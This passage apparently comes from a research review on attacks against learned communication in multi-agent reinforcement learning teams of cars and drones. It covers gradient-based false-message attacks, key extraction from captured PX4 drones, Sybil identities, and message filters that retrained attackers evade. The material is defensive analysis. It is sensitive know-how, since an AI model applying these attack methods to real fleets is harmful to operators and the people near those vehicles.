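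This attacker is "black-box" only in that it does not know the agents' networks. It still reads every agent's observations during the attack and can alter every message. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, let their attacker corrupt fewer than half of the messages that reach one agent. In a team of drones, getting live video from every camera may be harder than stealing a copy of the software.

### Attackers with less data, and insiders with more

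Work on attacks against observations suggests that an attacker could work from even less recorded data. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker that records observations but no actions, so it cannot build a surrogate policy. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. It then looks for small changes to the observations that make this prediction fail, on the theory that agents will stop cooperating when their observations no longer agree. For example, two robots that have to catch a target together will miss it if each sees it in a different place.

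In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks*, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for a strong attack. In several of the 22 tasks, this attack did at least as much damage as one that used an imitated policy, and in two StarCraft battles it did nearly as much as a white-box attack. The paper also includes a cruder attack that reads nothing and adds a fixed pattern, different for each agent. This often matched the imitation attack in simple grid worlds and warehouses, but in several StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise.

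Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, also imitated the team's policies and added a network that picks one victim and one harmful action at every step. Their attack cut the win rate of a 27-unit StarCraft team from 94 to 28 percent while altering the observations of only one unit at a time. But during training, the attacker had the team's true reward and could control the chosen victim's actions, which is far more access than a listener has.

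When a team shares its observations as messages, an altered message enters the receiver's network much as an altered observation does. These methods might therefore apply to messages too, although neither work tested that.

An insider may not need any of this. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, point out that cars that combine their sensor data typically run the same perception network. An attacker who controls one car can inspect its copy. Similarly, if the drones in a team share one policy, an attacker who captures one drone has the weights of all of them. White-box attacks on such teams are therefore more realistic than the term suggests, at least when the attacker has compromised an agent.

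### When an attack carries over to another team

An attacker might also train its own team for the same task, develop an attack against that team, and hope it works on the target team too. With learned messages this can fail, because two networks trained for the same task can arrange the same information differently. If the attacker's team puts "car ahead" in the third number of its messages and the target team puts it in the seventh, changing the third number will not hide the car from the target team.

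Tu and colleagues found in 2021 that attacks on cars that share sensor data were much less effective without access to the victims' own network. Their white-box attack reduced the detection score of two cars from 82.2 to 7.6, but an attack developed on a separately trained copy of the same network reduced it only to 81.3. To do better, the attacker had to listen to the victims' traffic and train its copy to send messages that a second network could not tell from the real ones. This lowered the score to 72.5. In a similar test in which agents viewed objects on a table from several sides, the same technique lowered the score from 66.3 to 42.6.

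The difficulty has since shrunk, but only for some designs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, attacked cars that have different kinds of sensors and so need a learned translation step to use each other's messages. Offline, they trained a network that reads the messages on the channel and produces a disturbance in about 2 milliseconds. Their strongest comparison attack, which optimized each disturbance from scratch, took 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame, too slow for cars that exchange data ten times a second.

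An attack trained on a translation system called HEAL lowered the score of another, STAMP, from 89.9 to 7.2. This was almost as effective as an attack trained on STAMP itself, which lowered the score to 6.3. A third system, CodeFilling, had a clean score of 87.6, and no attack trained on a different system lowered it below 84.7. CodeFilling sends entries from a fixed codebook, while HEAL and STAMP send continuous numbers.

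Wang and colleagues allowed much larger changes than Tu and colleagues did, large enough for random noise alone to cut HEAL's score from 86.6 to 74.4. Their results therefore don't show that a transferred attack would now defeat the older systems. These systems also aren't reinforcement learning teams. Still, the results suggest that transfer depends heavily on how messages are encoded, and that an attacker would benefit from recording the target team if it has its own learned code.

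### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

Even an attacker that has the weights must still decide which messages to change, whom to mislead and when. Standen and colleagues let their attacker alter some of the messages reaching one victim at a time, by a distance of at most 1, and looked for the choices that do the most damage.

For an agent with Q-values $Q(a)$, let

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}, \qquad D(a) = \max_b Q(b) - Q(a)$$

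so that $p(a)$ is a kind of confidence in action $a$ and $D(a)$ is the return that the agent expects to lose by taking it. The attacker changes the messages to increase one of three quantities:

- Untargeted loss, $-\log p(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the action the victim was going to take. Any other action will do.
- Maximum loss, $\log p(a^-)$, where $a^-$ is the action with the lowest Q-value. This aims for the worst mistake, which is usually also the hardest to cause.
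- Weighted loss, $\sum_a D(a)\log p(a) \,/\, \sum_a D(a)$, which favors each action in proportion to the expected loss.

In the earlier example with Q-values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76, a switch from the second action to the third is enough to satisfy the untargeted loss, though it lowers the Q-value by only 0.14. The maximum loss targets the first action, which lowers the Q-value by 0.8. The weighted loss puts 85 percent of its weight on the first action and 15 percent on the third.

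To find the most promising messages, the attacker calculates how strongly the chosen loss $L$ reacts to each number in a message. For the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, it adds up the sizes of these gradients:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

It alters the messages with the highest totals, chooses as its victim the agent whose top messages have the largest sum, and attacks only at steps where that sum exceeds a threshold. It creates the false message by projected gradient descent, taking 20 small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulling the message back whenever it moves too far from the original.

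Attacks did the most damage in the large traffic junction, where up to 20 cars share their observations. In the table, the attacker acts at about half of the time steps. The last four rows show older rules for choosing when and whom to attack, combined with the untargeted loss and a random choice of messages.

| Attack | Targeted actions changed | Return | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
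| None | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| Gradient ranking, maximum loss | 99% | −218.4 | 18.03 |
| Gradient ranking, weighted loss | 99% | −210.6 | 17.29 |
| Strike when the gap between best and worst Q-value is large | 96% | −188.7 | 15.23 |
| Strike when the best Q-value is high | 100% | −58.0 | 2.83 |
| Strike when the ratio of best to worst Q-value is high | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 |
| Strike when the Q-values are skewed | 100% | −29.5 | 0.16 |

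At 10 points each, collisions account for about 179 of the 190 points lost to the strongest attack. When the attacker struck at about three quarters of the steps, the simple rule based on the gap between Q-values did more damage than the gradient method, with a return of −261.1 and 22 collisions. Standen and colleagues report that their method had the greatest impact in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, and that in those it improved on the older rules by 42 percent on average.

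### Changing an action is not the same as doing harm

Two attacks in the table changed every action they targeted but caused almost no collisions. Cars in this game can only go or stop, and a car that stops on an empty road loses very little. An evaluation that counted changed actions would rank these two attacks above the one that caused 18 collisions.

The choice of loss made a similar difference. With gradient ranking and the untargeted loss, the return was −31.7, compared with −218.4 for the maximum loss. This is odd at first sight, because with only two actions, pushing the victim away from one means pushing it toward the other. The formulas point to an explanation that the researchers do not spell out. If $p$ is the victim's confidence in its preferred action and $s$ is the sensitivity of the gap between the two Q-values to the message, the gradients have these sizes:

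$$\text{untargeted: } (1-p)\,s \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } p\,s$$

Both losses push the message in the same direction, so they produce the same false message for a given car at a given moment, but they select different cars and moments to attack. A car that is 55 percent confident in its action expects to lose about 0.2 points if it does the opposite, while a car that is 99 percent confident expects to lose about 4.6. If the two cars are equally sensitive to messages, the untargeted loss scores the undecided car 45 times higher than the confident one, so the attacker focuses on decisions that hardly matter. The maximum loss scores the confident car almost twice as high as the undecided one, so the attacker focuses on a car that is sure it must brake.

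The choice of which message to alter mattered much less in this task. With the maximum loss, choosing messages at random gave a return of −227.7, slightly worse for the team than choosing them by gradient. Choosing by gradient helped the attacker more in a version of predator-prey with diagonal moves. There, with the weighted loss and the highest attack rate, it reduced the team's return from 35.6 to 17.1, while random choice reduced it to 20.8.

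Some attacks improved performance. In a navigation task where three agents have to find a place on a grid, the team with shared observations earned a return of 1.56 when it was not attacked. Under the maximum-loss attack at about a quarter of the steps, the return rose to 1.98 and the average number of agents that arrived rose from 2.70 to 2.88. The same attack at about three quarters of the steps cut the return to 0.48. Standen and colleagues take the improvements as a sign that their teams were not as well trained as they had assumed. If an agent's Q-values are wrong, the action it rates worst may be a good one, so an attack that makes the agent take that action can help the team.

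An attack that relies on the victim's own estimates can fail because the team resists false messages or because the estimates are poor, so its failure alone is not a reason to trust the team. Comparing the team's performance without an attack to that of a strong known solution would help distinguish the two explanations.

Counting changed decisions can also mislead in a system that predicts future motion. Zhang and colleagues shifted the apparent position of a nearby car by at most half a meter per frame. They succeeded in 75 to 94 percent of single-frame tests, but over whole scenes only 25 to 50 percent of cases led to a predicted danger. However, small shifts in the same direction added up over several frames, putting the car's predicted path off by up to 10 meters on average. In a driving simulation with the attack running throughout, the victim braked without cause in 75 percent of the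 scenarios designed to make it do so.

### Is RIAL robust, or was the attack too small?

Teams trained with RIAL, which choose each message from a small set of symbols, were almost unharmed in the same experiments. In the large traffic junction, the worst attack lowered the return only from −25.8 to −32.8 and raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67 per episode. The maximum-loss attack, so damaging with shared observations, left the return at −24.9 when it was applied at about half of the steps. In predator-prey with diagonal moves, it cut the return from 35.5 to 29.7 at the highest rate, but the team caught as many prey as before, only more slowly. The loss was severe in relative terms only in navigation, where the return fell from 0.68 to about zero.

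The limit on the size of the changes may explain much of why discrete messages appeared safe. Standen and colleagues gave their RIAL team four symbols, each a pair of numbers equal to 1 or −1, so the symbols form the corners of a square with sides of length 2. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, which is too little to turn one symbol into another. The researchers mention that a receiver could replace any altered message with the nearest valid one, but they did not test this.

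The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose the attacker adds $(d_1, d_2)$ to a symbol, with $d_1^2 + d_2^2 < 1$. Then $|d_1|$ and $|d_2|$ are both less than 1, so neither number in the message changes sign. The signs determine which corner is nearest, so rounding always recovers the original symbol. For example, $(1, 1)$ altered by $(-0.6, -0.7)$ becomes $(0.4, 0.3)$, which rounds back to $(1, 1)$. At a distance of exactly 1, the attacker can at most reach the midpoint between two corners, such as $(0, 1)$, where the result depends on how the receiver breaks ties.

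A receiver with this extra rounding step would thus have undone practically every attack in the RIAL experiments. But the calculation also shows that the experiments barely tested RIAL's resistance to lies, because the attacker could never turn one symbol into another, as a compromised agent would. Rounding offers no protection against a false message that is a valid symbol, and an attacker with the weights could try all three false symbols at each step.

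The team may also have relied little on its messages. An agent that ignores messages can't be misled by them, but it doesn't benefit from them either. Comparing the RIAL team with one that has no messages would show whether this was the case.

Results from other discrete systems are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues found that the usual gradient attacks barely affected CodeFilling, whose score stayed at 80.0 or above at their standard limit. Their own attack, trained on CodeFilling, lowered the score to 70.9 by changing far more of the codebook entries. Even an attacker that could swap entries freely lowered it only to 68.6. The codebook did limit the damage, but it was less safe than the gradient attacks had made it look. Wu and colleagues' bit-flipping attacker used only valid messages, 16-bit strings that an honest agent could also have sent.

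## Would signed and encrypted radio links stop these attacks on drones?

Signed radio links would stop outsiders from forging or altering messages, but they would not stop a compromised drone from sending false ones. The bit-flipping attack of Wu and colleagues depends on reading and changing messages in transit, which good cryptography prevents. It would not prevent the attack of Xue and colleagues, in which a malicious agent falsifies its messages before the radio sends them.

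### What each protection checks

The simplest protection is a parity bit, which the sender adds to make the total number of ones in the message even. The message 1011 has three ones, so the sender appends a 1. If noise then flips one bit, the total becomes odd and the receiver discards the message, but if noise flips two bits, the receiver misses the error. A checksum is a longer number computed from the whole message, and it catches many more accidental errors. Neither stops an attacker, who can alter the message and recompute the parity bit or checksum because the calculation involves no secret.

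Encryption scrambles a message so that only holders of a secret key can read it. An attacker could then no longer record a team's messages and train on them, but it might still be able to change them. Many ciphers combine each message bit $m$ with a secret bit $k$ using exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The drone transmits $c = m \oplus k$. If an interceptor flips this bit, the receiver decrypts it to

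$$(c \oplus 1) \oplus k = m \oplus 1$$

so the message bit flips too, although the interceptor never learned what it was. Unless the interceptor can guess the content, its changes amount to random flipping, which did much less damage than chosen flips in the simulations of Wu and colleagues.

Message authentication prevents such changes. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and attaches it. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Many drones and ground stations communicate through a protocol named MAVLink. Its current version, MAVLink 2, offers this protection under the name of signing, and MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the code as

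$$\text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key, message, checksum, link number, timestamp})$$

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. An attacker without the key has to guess which of $2^{48}$ possible codes is correct, which would take over 4,000 years on average at a thousand guesses per second.

With true digital signatures, each drone signs with a private key that no other drone has, and its teammates check the signature with a matching public key. This takes more bandwidth, since a common type of signature is 64 bytes long, twice the length of a FoodCollector message if each of its eight numbers takes four bytes. Alternatively, each pair of drones can share its own key. A team of nine then needs 36 keys, and a drone has to attach a separate code for each receiver.

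A recording of a genuine message still carries a valid code, so an attacker could replay it. Timestamps and counters let receivers recognize old messages. A MAVLink receiver should reject a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. Under these rules, an interceptor could still hold back genuine messages and deliver them up to a minute late. By then, a drone flying at 10 meters per second could be 600 meters from the position it reported.

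| Protection | Outside forger | Interceptor | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity bit or checksum | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Encryption alone | Cannot choose what the receiver decrypts, but can replay recordings | Cannot read messages, but may be able to flip bits blindly | Not stopped |
| Authentication with a shared team key | Can only replay recordings | Cannot alter messages, but can replay, delay or block them | Not stopped, and can pose as any teammate |
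| Individual signatures | Can only replay recordings | Cannot alter messages, but can replay, delay or block them | Not stopped, but can send only under its own identity |
| Authentication with timestamps or counters | Stopped | Can only block messages or delay them briefly | Not stopped |

Signing and encrypting messages does not stop an attacker from jamming them. A jammed team loses the benefit of communicating and may do worse than a team that never had messages, because its policies learned to rely on them.

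### A valid signature on a false report

Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. In the earlier example, a drone that receives seven reports of position 10 and one of 90 flies to 20, even if all eight teammates sign their reports.

Many swarms check a drone's identity only when it joins. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may capture a drone or take over its software after that. The drone may then cooperate for a while before sending false data. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) warns that a single compromised member can disrupt an entire swarm that lacks strong authentication and integrity checks. The warning also applies to swarms that have these checks, because a compromised member can pass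 both.

A shared key makes a capture much worse, because every drone that can verify a message with the key can also create one under any identity. Suppose the captured drone's forgeries replace four of the seven honest reports. Five reports then give 90 and three give 10, so the average is 60 and most of the reports are false. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only a minority of the messages, and a single capture can break that assumption. With individual signatures, the attacker would have to capture four of the eight teammates to break it.

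The key may be easy to extract from a captured drone. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, stores it on a removable memory card, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that anyone with physical access to the card can read it. A chip that never releases its key would prevent this, but an attacker controlling the drone's software could still have the chip sign false messages. PX4 also rejects key changes while a drone is armed, meaning ready to fly or already flying. This stops an attacker from changing the key in flight, but a team that loses a drone during a mission can't replace its shared key until the others have landed.

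Physical capture also exposes a weakness in PX4's protection against replay. Most operators switch a drone off by unplugging its battery, so the timestamp on the card usually stays at the day they installed the key. If the drone restarts without another source of the correct time, it may accept recordings that it should reject as too old.

### False identities

In a Sybil attack, one attacker invents many identities to gain more influence than a single member should have. Suppose a drone hears from eight honest teammates who report position 10, and also accepts reports from anyone else in radio range. An attacker with a single transmitter can pose as nine new drones and outvote the teammates.

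Any defense that counts senders therefore depends on authenticated identities, whether it takes a vote, discards the most extreme reports or keeps a trust score for each sender. A bad trust score has no effect if the sender can return under a new name. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that Sybil attacks are always possible in practical distributed networks without a central authority to vouch for identities. In a team with a fixed list of members, whoever wrote the list is that authority, so an attacker can impersonate only existing members.

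When each drone has its own signature, copying a drone does not increase its influence. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that all copies of one identity carry the same digital signature, so receivers can count them as one sender. This works only if the authority issues one key to each genuine drone and the attacker does not steal more keys. Issuing keys is simple for nine drones with one owner, but harder when robots from different owners keep joining and leaving.

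### Recognizing a transmitter by its signal

In *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) detected false identities without cryptographic keys. In their system, ground robots report their positions over Wi-Fi, and flying robots use the reports to decide where to go. A malicious ground robot can invent other robots by changing the identity in its messages, but all the messages come from the same antenna.

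Each flying robot has two antennas 20 centimeters apart and spins once in place while it listens. It compares the two received signals to work out how much power arrives from each direction. In open space, a signal arrives only along the direct line from its sender. Indoors, walls reflect it, producing a pattern that depends on the sender's location. The sender can't disguise itself by changing its transmission power, because this affects both antennas equally.

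The flying robot then calculates its confidence in each ground robot $i$:

$$\alpha_i = \beta_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-\gamma_{ij})$$

The value $\beta_i$ is close to 1 if robot $i$'s signal comes from the direction of its reported position, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is close to 1 if the signals of robots $i$ and $j$ have the same pattern. If one robot invents six others, all their patterns match, so confidence in each of them falls to nearly zero. The researchers treated a robot as false if its confidence was below 0.5. They compared this with a simpler method that uses only signal strength.

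| Attacker | False identities detected | Genuine robots flagged | Detected by signal strength | Flagged by signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100.0% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

These percentages are all consistent with totals of 27 false and 33 genuine robots, so one more mistake would probably change a figure by 3 or 4 points. Even a 3 percent false-alarm rate could be a problem in a larger team. If the errors are independent, a drone that checks eight honest teammates would wrongly flag at least one of them 22 percent of the time.

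The method worked well in two tasks. In the first, two flying robots had to position themselves close to the ground robots. In 12 runs, false identities drew them an average of 3.77 meters from the best position when they had no defense, but only 0.02 meters when they weighted each report by its confidence. In the second, a flying robot delivered packages to two genuine recipients while an attacker reported six false ones. Serving all eight would have meant flying about 42 meters. With the defense, the robot flew 12.05 meters on average, close to the 10.91 needed for the genuine recipients alone, compared with 20.92 meters with the signal-strength method.

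These tests took place in an 8-by-10-meter room, where reflections helped to separate the signals. Gil and colleagues also tested the method in a chamber that absorbs reflections. There, when an attacker was directly in line with a genuine robot, the receiver lost confidence in the genuine robot too. The problem disappeared once the two were 3 degrees apart. Drones high above open ground may receive few reflections, so the chamber results could be the better guide to their performance. At 500 meters from the receiver, 3 degrees is a gap of 26 meters.

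*Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes a method that needs only one antenna. The robot carries small tags that reflect incoming signals in turn, which adds distinguishing detail to each signal. Radio noise affects both kinds of method, so they can make a successful Sybil attack unlikely but, unlike digital signatures, can't rule it out.

Gil and colleagues also assume that each attacker has a single antenna and that the flying robots are honest. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could pass as several robots. The method checks only identities and reported positions, so a compromised drone that gives its true position can still report a nonexistent target.

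### Do drones in use sign their messages?

Many drones do not use signed links, because MAVLink signing is off until someone installs a key. Until then, PX4 sends every message unsigned and accepts every message it receives. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* describes this as a deliberate choice for development and testing, and makes the company that builds or integrates the drone responsible for securing it. On an unsecured link, anyone in range can change a drone's route, switch off its motors or run commands on its computer.

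In March 2026, the US government's vulnerability database listed the missing default as a security flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) shows a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, assigned by the government's industrial cybersecurity team rather than NIST. The accompanying advisory, CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), names transportation, emergency services and the defense industry among the affected sectors.

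ArduPilot, the other major open-source autopilot, also leaves users to set up signing. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* explains that signing determines only which commands the autopilot accepts. The drone still sends its data to listeners without the key, and connections using the older MAVLink 1 remain unprotected. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that users often leave signing disabled, but gives no figures.

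Even with signing on, PX4 accepts a few types of unsigned message for safety reasons. One is a regular signal that a device is present. On links set up for air-traffic receivers, PX4 also accepts unsigned reports of nearby aircraft, so a forged report might make the drone avoid an aircraft that does not exist. As an alternative to signing, PX4 recommends an encrypted and authenticated radio link or private network, because either protects all traffic and not only MAVLink messages.

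### From one drone to the rest of the fleet

An infected drone can also attack the ground station that controls it, and through the station the rest of the fleet, as Aleks (2026) described in an October talk at a developer conference. An audit of six popular programs for controlling MAVLink drones found 14 weaknesses, all caused by misplaced trust in incoming messages. Two of the resulting attacks gave the attacker full control of the operator's computer. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, adds that an infected drone can attack other drones directly, because they already trust it and are in contact with it.

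These attacks exploit programming errors in the software that reads messages, while the attacks on learned teams exploit how a policy responds to well-formed messages. Software updates can fix those errors, but they do not make a policy less likely to act on adversarial messages. Signing does little to stop either kind of attack if the infected drone holds a valid key.

### Do fielded swarms exchange learned messages?

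No public evidence shows a fielded swarm that uses learned messages, though military drones do pass data to one another. Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network in February 2026 and has since fitted long-range drones with mesh radios, which relay signals from one drone to the next. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) reports that these networks have extended Russia's control range to 175 kilometers. But Moroziuk (2026) explains in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that the radios carry an operator's commands in one direction and live video in the other. A human makes the decisions that a learned policy would make in the simulated teams.

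Enemies also capture these radios. For *China's drone modem pipeline* (Zayakin and Ryan X, 2026), a correspondent in Ukraine examined a mesh modem found in a Russian Gerbera drone. The investigation traced the manufacturer and did not set out to extract keys, but it shows that a defense for military drones has to allow for captured equipment.

Swarms with more autonomy also seem to rely on conventional messages. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the news agency's article, describes a demonstration by the American company Auterion in which five small drones struck a tank with chalk charges. The operator used video from the lead drone to choose a separate aim point for each drone, and the drones flew the last 200 meters on their own. The account does not mention learned communication. In civilian use, operators generally still control groups of drones centrally over mobile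 networks, according to Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026). Fraunhofer's researchers are developing a decentralized alternative.

Such a swarm may exist without public evidence, since armed forces seldom reveal how their software works. Cyberwarcon's *Hacking Drone Warfare* (2025) notes that even details of real cyberattacks on drones are scarce. A drone can also be vulnerable to false messages from a teammate without using learned messages, since the drone that averages position reports follows a fixed rule.

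## Can a team detect false messages and repair them?

A message filter can undo much of the damage from an attack it has trained on, but an attacker that retrains against the filter can restore much of that damage. Teams need such a defense because a compromised drone can still validly sign false messages, so its teammates can judge a message only by its content. Xue and colleagues built a filter to counter their own attack, in which one team member falsifies its messages.

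### A detector and a reconstructor

The filter consists of two small neural networks. The first, an anomaly detector, takes one message at a time and outputs the probability that it is false. The filter then flags the message at random, with that probability. The second network, a reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with an estimate of what the sender would have sent without the attack. All other messages pass through unchanged.

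The repair can work without being exact. In the earlier example, the false message raised the third action's Q-value from 0.76 to 0.93, above the second action's 0.9. Xue and colleagues show it at 0.85 after the repair, which is still too high, but the second action has the highest Q-value again.

Training the filter maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\right)\right] + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log h(y_i \mid m_i)\right] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_i^{\text{out}} - g(m_i)\right)^2\right]$$

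Here $m_i$ is the message received from agent $i$, $m_i^{\text{out}}$ is the message before any attack, $h$ is the detector, $g$ is the reconstructor, and $y_i$ is the label for whether the message is false.

The first term is the PPO term used to train the attacker, but $A_i$ and $\rho_i$ now refer to the decision whether to flag message $i$, and the reward is the team's. This term needs no labels, but the team's reward is weak evidence of whether any single flag was correct, so a detector trained on reward alone could learn a poor rule.

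The second term trains the detector with the true labels. If the detector gives a false message a 0.9 probability of being false, the logarithm of that probability is −0.11. If it gives only 0.1, the logarithm is −2.30, a much larger penalty.

The third term trains the reconstructor to return the original message. The training data include honest messages, which the reconstructor is trained to return as they are, so an honest message flagged by mistake should come through almost unchanged.

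Researchers can easily label messages in a simulator because they choose which agent sends false ones and keep a copy of each original message. A deployed team lacks this information, so the filter can learn only from attacks that its designers thought to simulate.

The detector also takes only the message as input. Without the receiver's observation or the sender's previous messages, it can't detect a false message that would have been normal in another situation. The reconstructor can recover the original only if the false message still contains some trace of it. Xue and colleagues also describe an attacker that sends a weighted mix of the original and a false message. If the false part has all the weight, no trace remains, and the reconstructor can at best produce a typical message.

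### Where the filter has to sit

The detector checks each message separately, so it must run before the receiver combines them. Once CommNet has averaged the messages, a filter can only try to correct the average. The paper's diagrams are inconsistent about the order, with one placing the filter before the combining step and the other after it.

If all traffic passes through a central node, one filter at that node is enough. In a decentralized team, every receiver needs its own filter between its radio and its policy. A filter on the sending side would be useless against a compromised agent because the agent controls its own software.

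False information is harder to filter once it has been relayed. In the earlier chain of four drones, A's lie reaches D through B and C, but only B receives A's message directly. If B's filter misses it, C and D receive messages from honest senders that mix true and false information. A filter trained to recognize A's altered messages may not recognize these mixed ones.

### How much the filter recovers

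In the clearest test, at the small traffic junction, the filter raised TarMAC's success rate under attack from 87.2 to 96.41 percent, recovering about 73 percent of the loss caused by the attack. At the large junction, the rate rose from 88.75 to 93.23 percent, but the margin of error was 8 points, so this is weak evidence of any recovery.

The StarCraft teams, which use NDQ, recovered to win rates of about 60 percent on one map and 55 percent on the other. CommNet's return in predator-prey rose steadily toward its level without an attack.

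Xue and colleagues also tested each part of the filter by replacing it with a random substitute. The team hardly recovered when a generator of random messages replaced the reconstructor. It also did poorly when the agent whose message would be reconstructed was chosen at random instead of by the detector. These tests leave out two simpler filters that might work. One would drop flagged messages without replacing them. The other would have no detector and would pass every message through the reconstructor, which has already learned to leave honest messages unchanged.

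The filter also worked when two of the four agents in a StarCraft team were malicious, although it took much longer to train. These two agents chose their messages independently, since Xue and colleagues assume that malicious agents avoid coordinating so that they stay hidden. Coordinated attackers did more damage to the cars that share sensor data, and they could also be harder to filter.

### What happens when the attacker retrains

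In all of these tests, the filter faced the same frozen attacker it had trained against. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train again. CommNet's return fell by about 30 percent in the version of predator-prey with no penalty for failed catches, and by about 20 percent in the version with a half-point penalty. Without a filter, the original attack had reduced the return by 40 and 33 percent, respectively. The StarCraft win rate also dropped significantly.

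The filter may therefore still have limited the damage, but the comparison is rough because the researchers stopped training the original attacker once it did a preset amount of damage. They call a single filter brittle and easy to exploit.

To retrain, the attacker needs a copy of the team and its filter, and many practice episodes in which it can observe the reward. The attacker could get the copy by capturing a drone, because each drone carries the filter on board, but would still need a simulator to run the practice episodes.

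### Training many filters against many attackers

Xue and colleagues responded with R-MACRL, which treats attack and defense as a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever return the filter saves for the team is a loss for the attacker. The defender looks for the filter that does best against the attacker most damaging to it:

$$\max_{\text{filter}}\ \min_{\text{attacker}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

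A random mixture of filters can do better here than any one filter. Suppose a team has two filters and faces two attackers, with these invented returns:

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Filter 2 | 25 | 35 |

The team is guaranteed a return of only 20 with filter 1 alone and 25 with filter 2 alone. If it uses filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 otherwise, its average return is 30 against either A or B. If the attacker picks A and B equally often, the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own mixture. The team's mixture protects it only as long as the attacker can't tell which filter is in use.

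Real attackers are not limited to two choices. R-MACRL therefore enlarges the table step by step, using a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with a small set of filters and a small set of attackers. Run every filter against every attacker and enter the average returns in a table.
2. Calculate the equilibrium mixtures for that table.
3. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
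4. Add both to their sets, fill in the missing returns and calculate the new mixtures.
5. Repeat until training produces nothing new or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

In the example, a new attacker might hold filter 1 to 30 and filter 2 to 15, which lowers the mixture's average to 20. Training then rewards the next filter for stopping that attack. Each round requires two more training runs and a new row and column of test games. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) list extra training and deployment overhead among the drawbacks of such defenses.

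The table compares the team's expected return with a single filter and with R-MACRL.

| Design and task | Single filter | R-MACRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, failed catches cost nothing | 40.74 | 41.75 | 1.01 |
| CommNet, failed catches cost half a point | 31.91 | 35.38 | 3.47 |
| TarMAC, up to 5 cars | −4.24 | −4.08 | 0.16 |
| TarMAC, up to 20 cars | −9.80 | −9.33 | 0.47 |
| NDQ, three Banelings | 11.32 | 12.36 | 1.04 |
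| NDQ, one Overseer and two Roaches | 16.33 | 17.70 | 1.37 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. A catch in predator-prey earns 10 points, so the first gain (2.5%) equals one extra catch every ten episodes and the second (10.9%) about one every three. The earlier results probably use a different scale, so it is hard to say how much of the original damage these gains repair. The earlier figures imply clean returns of about 38 and 30, but both methods score higher than that even under attack.

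Xue and colleagues also do not report training a new attacker against the finished mixture, the kind of test that had revealed the single filter's weakness. R-MACRL's advantage over a single filter is therefore evidence of better protection against the attackers in the game, but little evidence of better protection against new ones.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) ran such a test in another field, the detection of online influence operations, by freezing four detectors and training fresh attackers against each. In the worst case, attackers evaded a detector with static training 81 percent of the time, but evaded the one from the full co-evolution method only 23 percent of the time. A detector that had co-evolved with just one kind of attacker missed up to 64 percent. These results support training against a varied population, although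 each fresh attacker had only 100 training updates and might have done better with more.

### How many alarms are false?

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. Xue and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, so suppose a detector catches 95 percent of false messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If one of a drone's eight teammates sends only false messages, the drone receives 60 false and 420 honest messages in 60 steps. The detector flags 57 of the false ones and 21 of the honest ones, so about 27 percent of its flags are wrong.

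If $q$ is the share of messages that are false, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest messages that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{tq}{tq + f(1-q)}$$

| Situation | False messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mission, attacked throughout | 57 of 60 | 21 of 420 | 73% |
| 100 missions, one of them attacked | 57 of 60 | 2,397 of 47,940 | 2.3% |

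For half of its flags to be correct in the second case, the detector could flag at most about one in 840 honest messages (0.12 percent).

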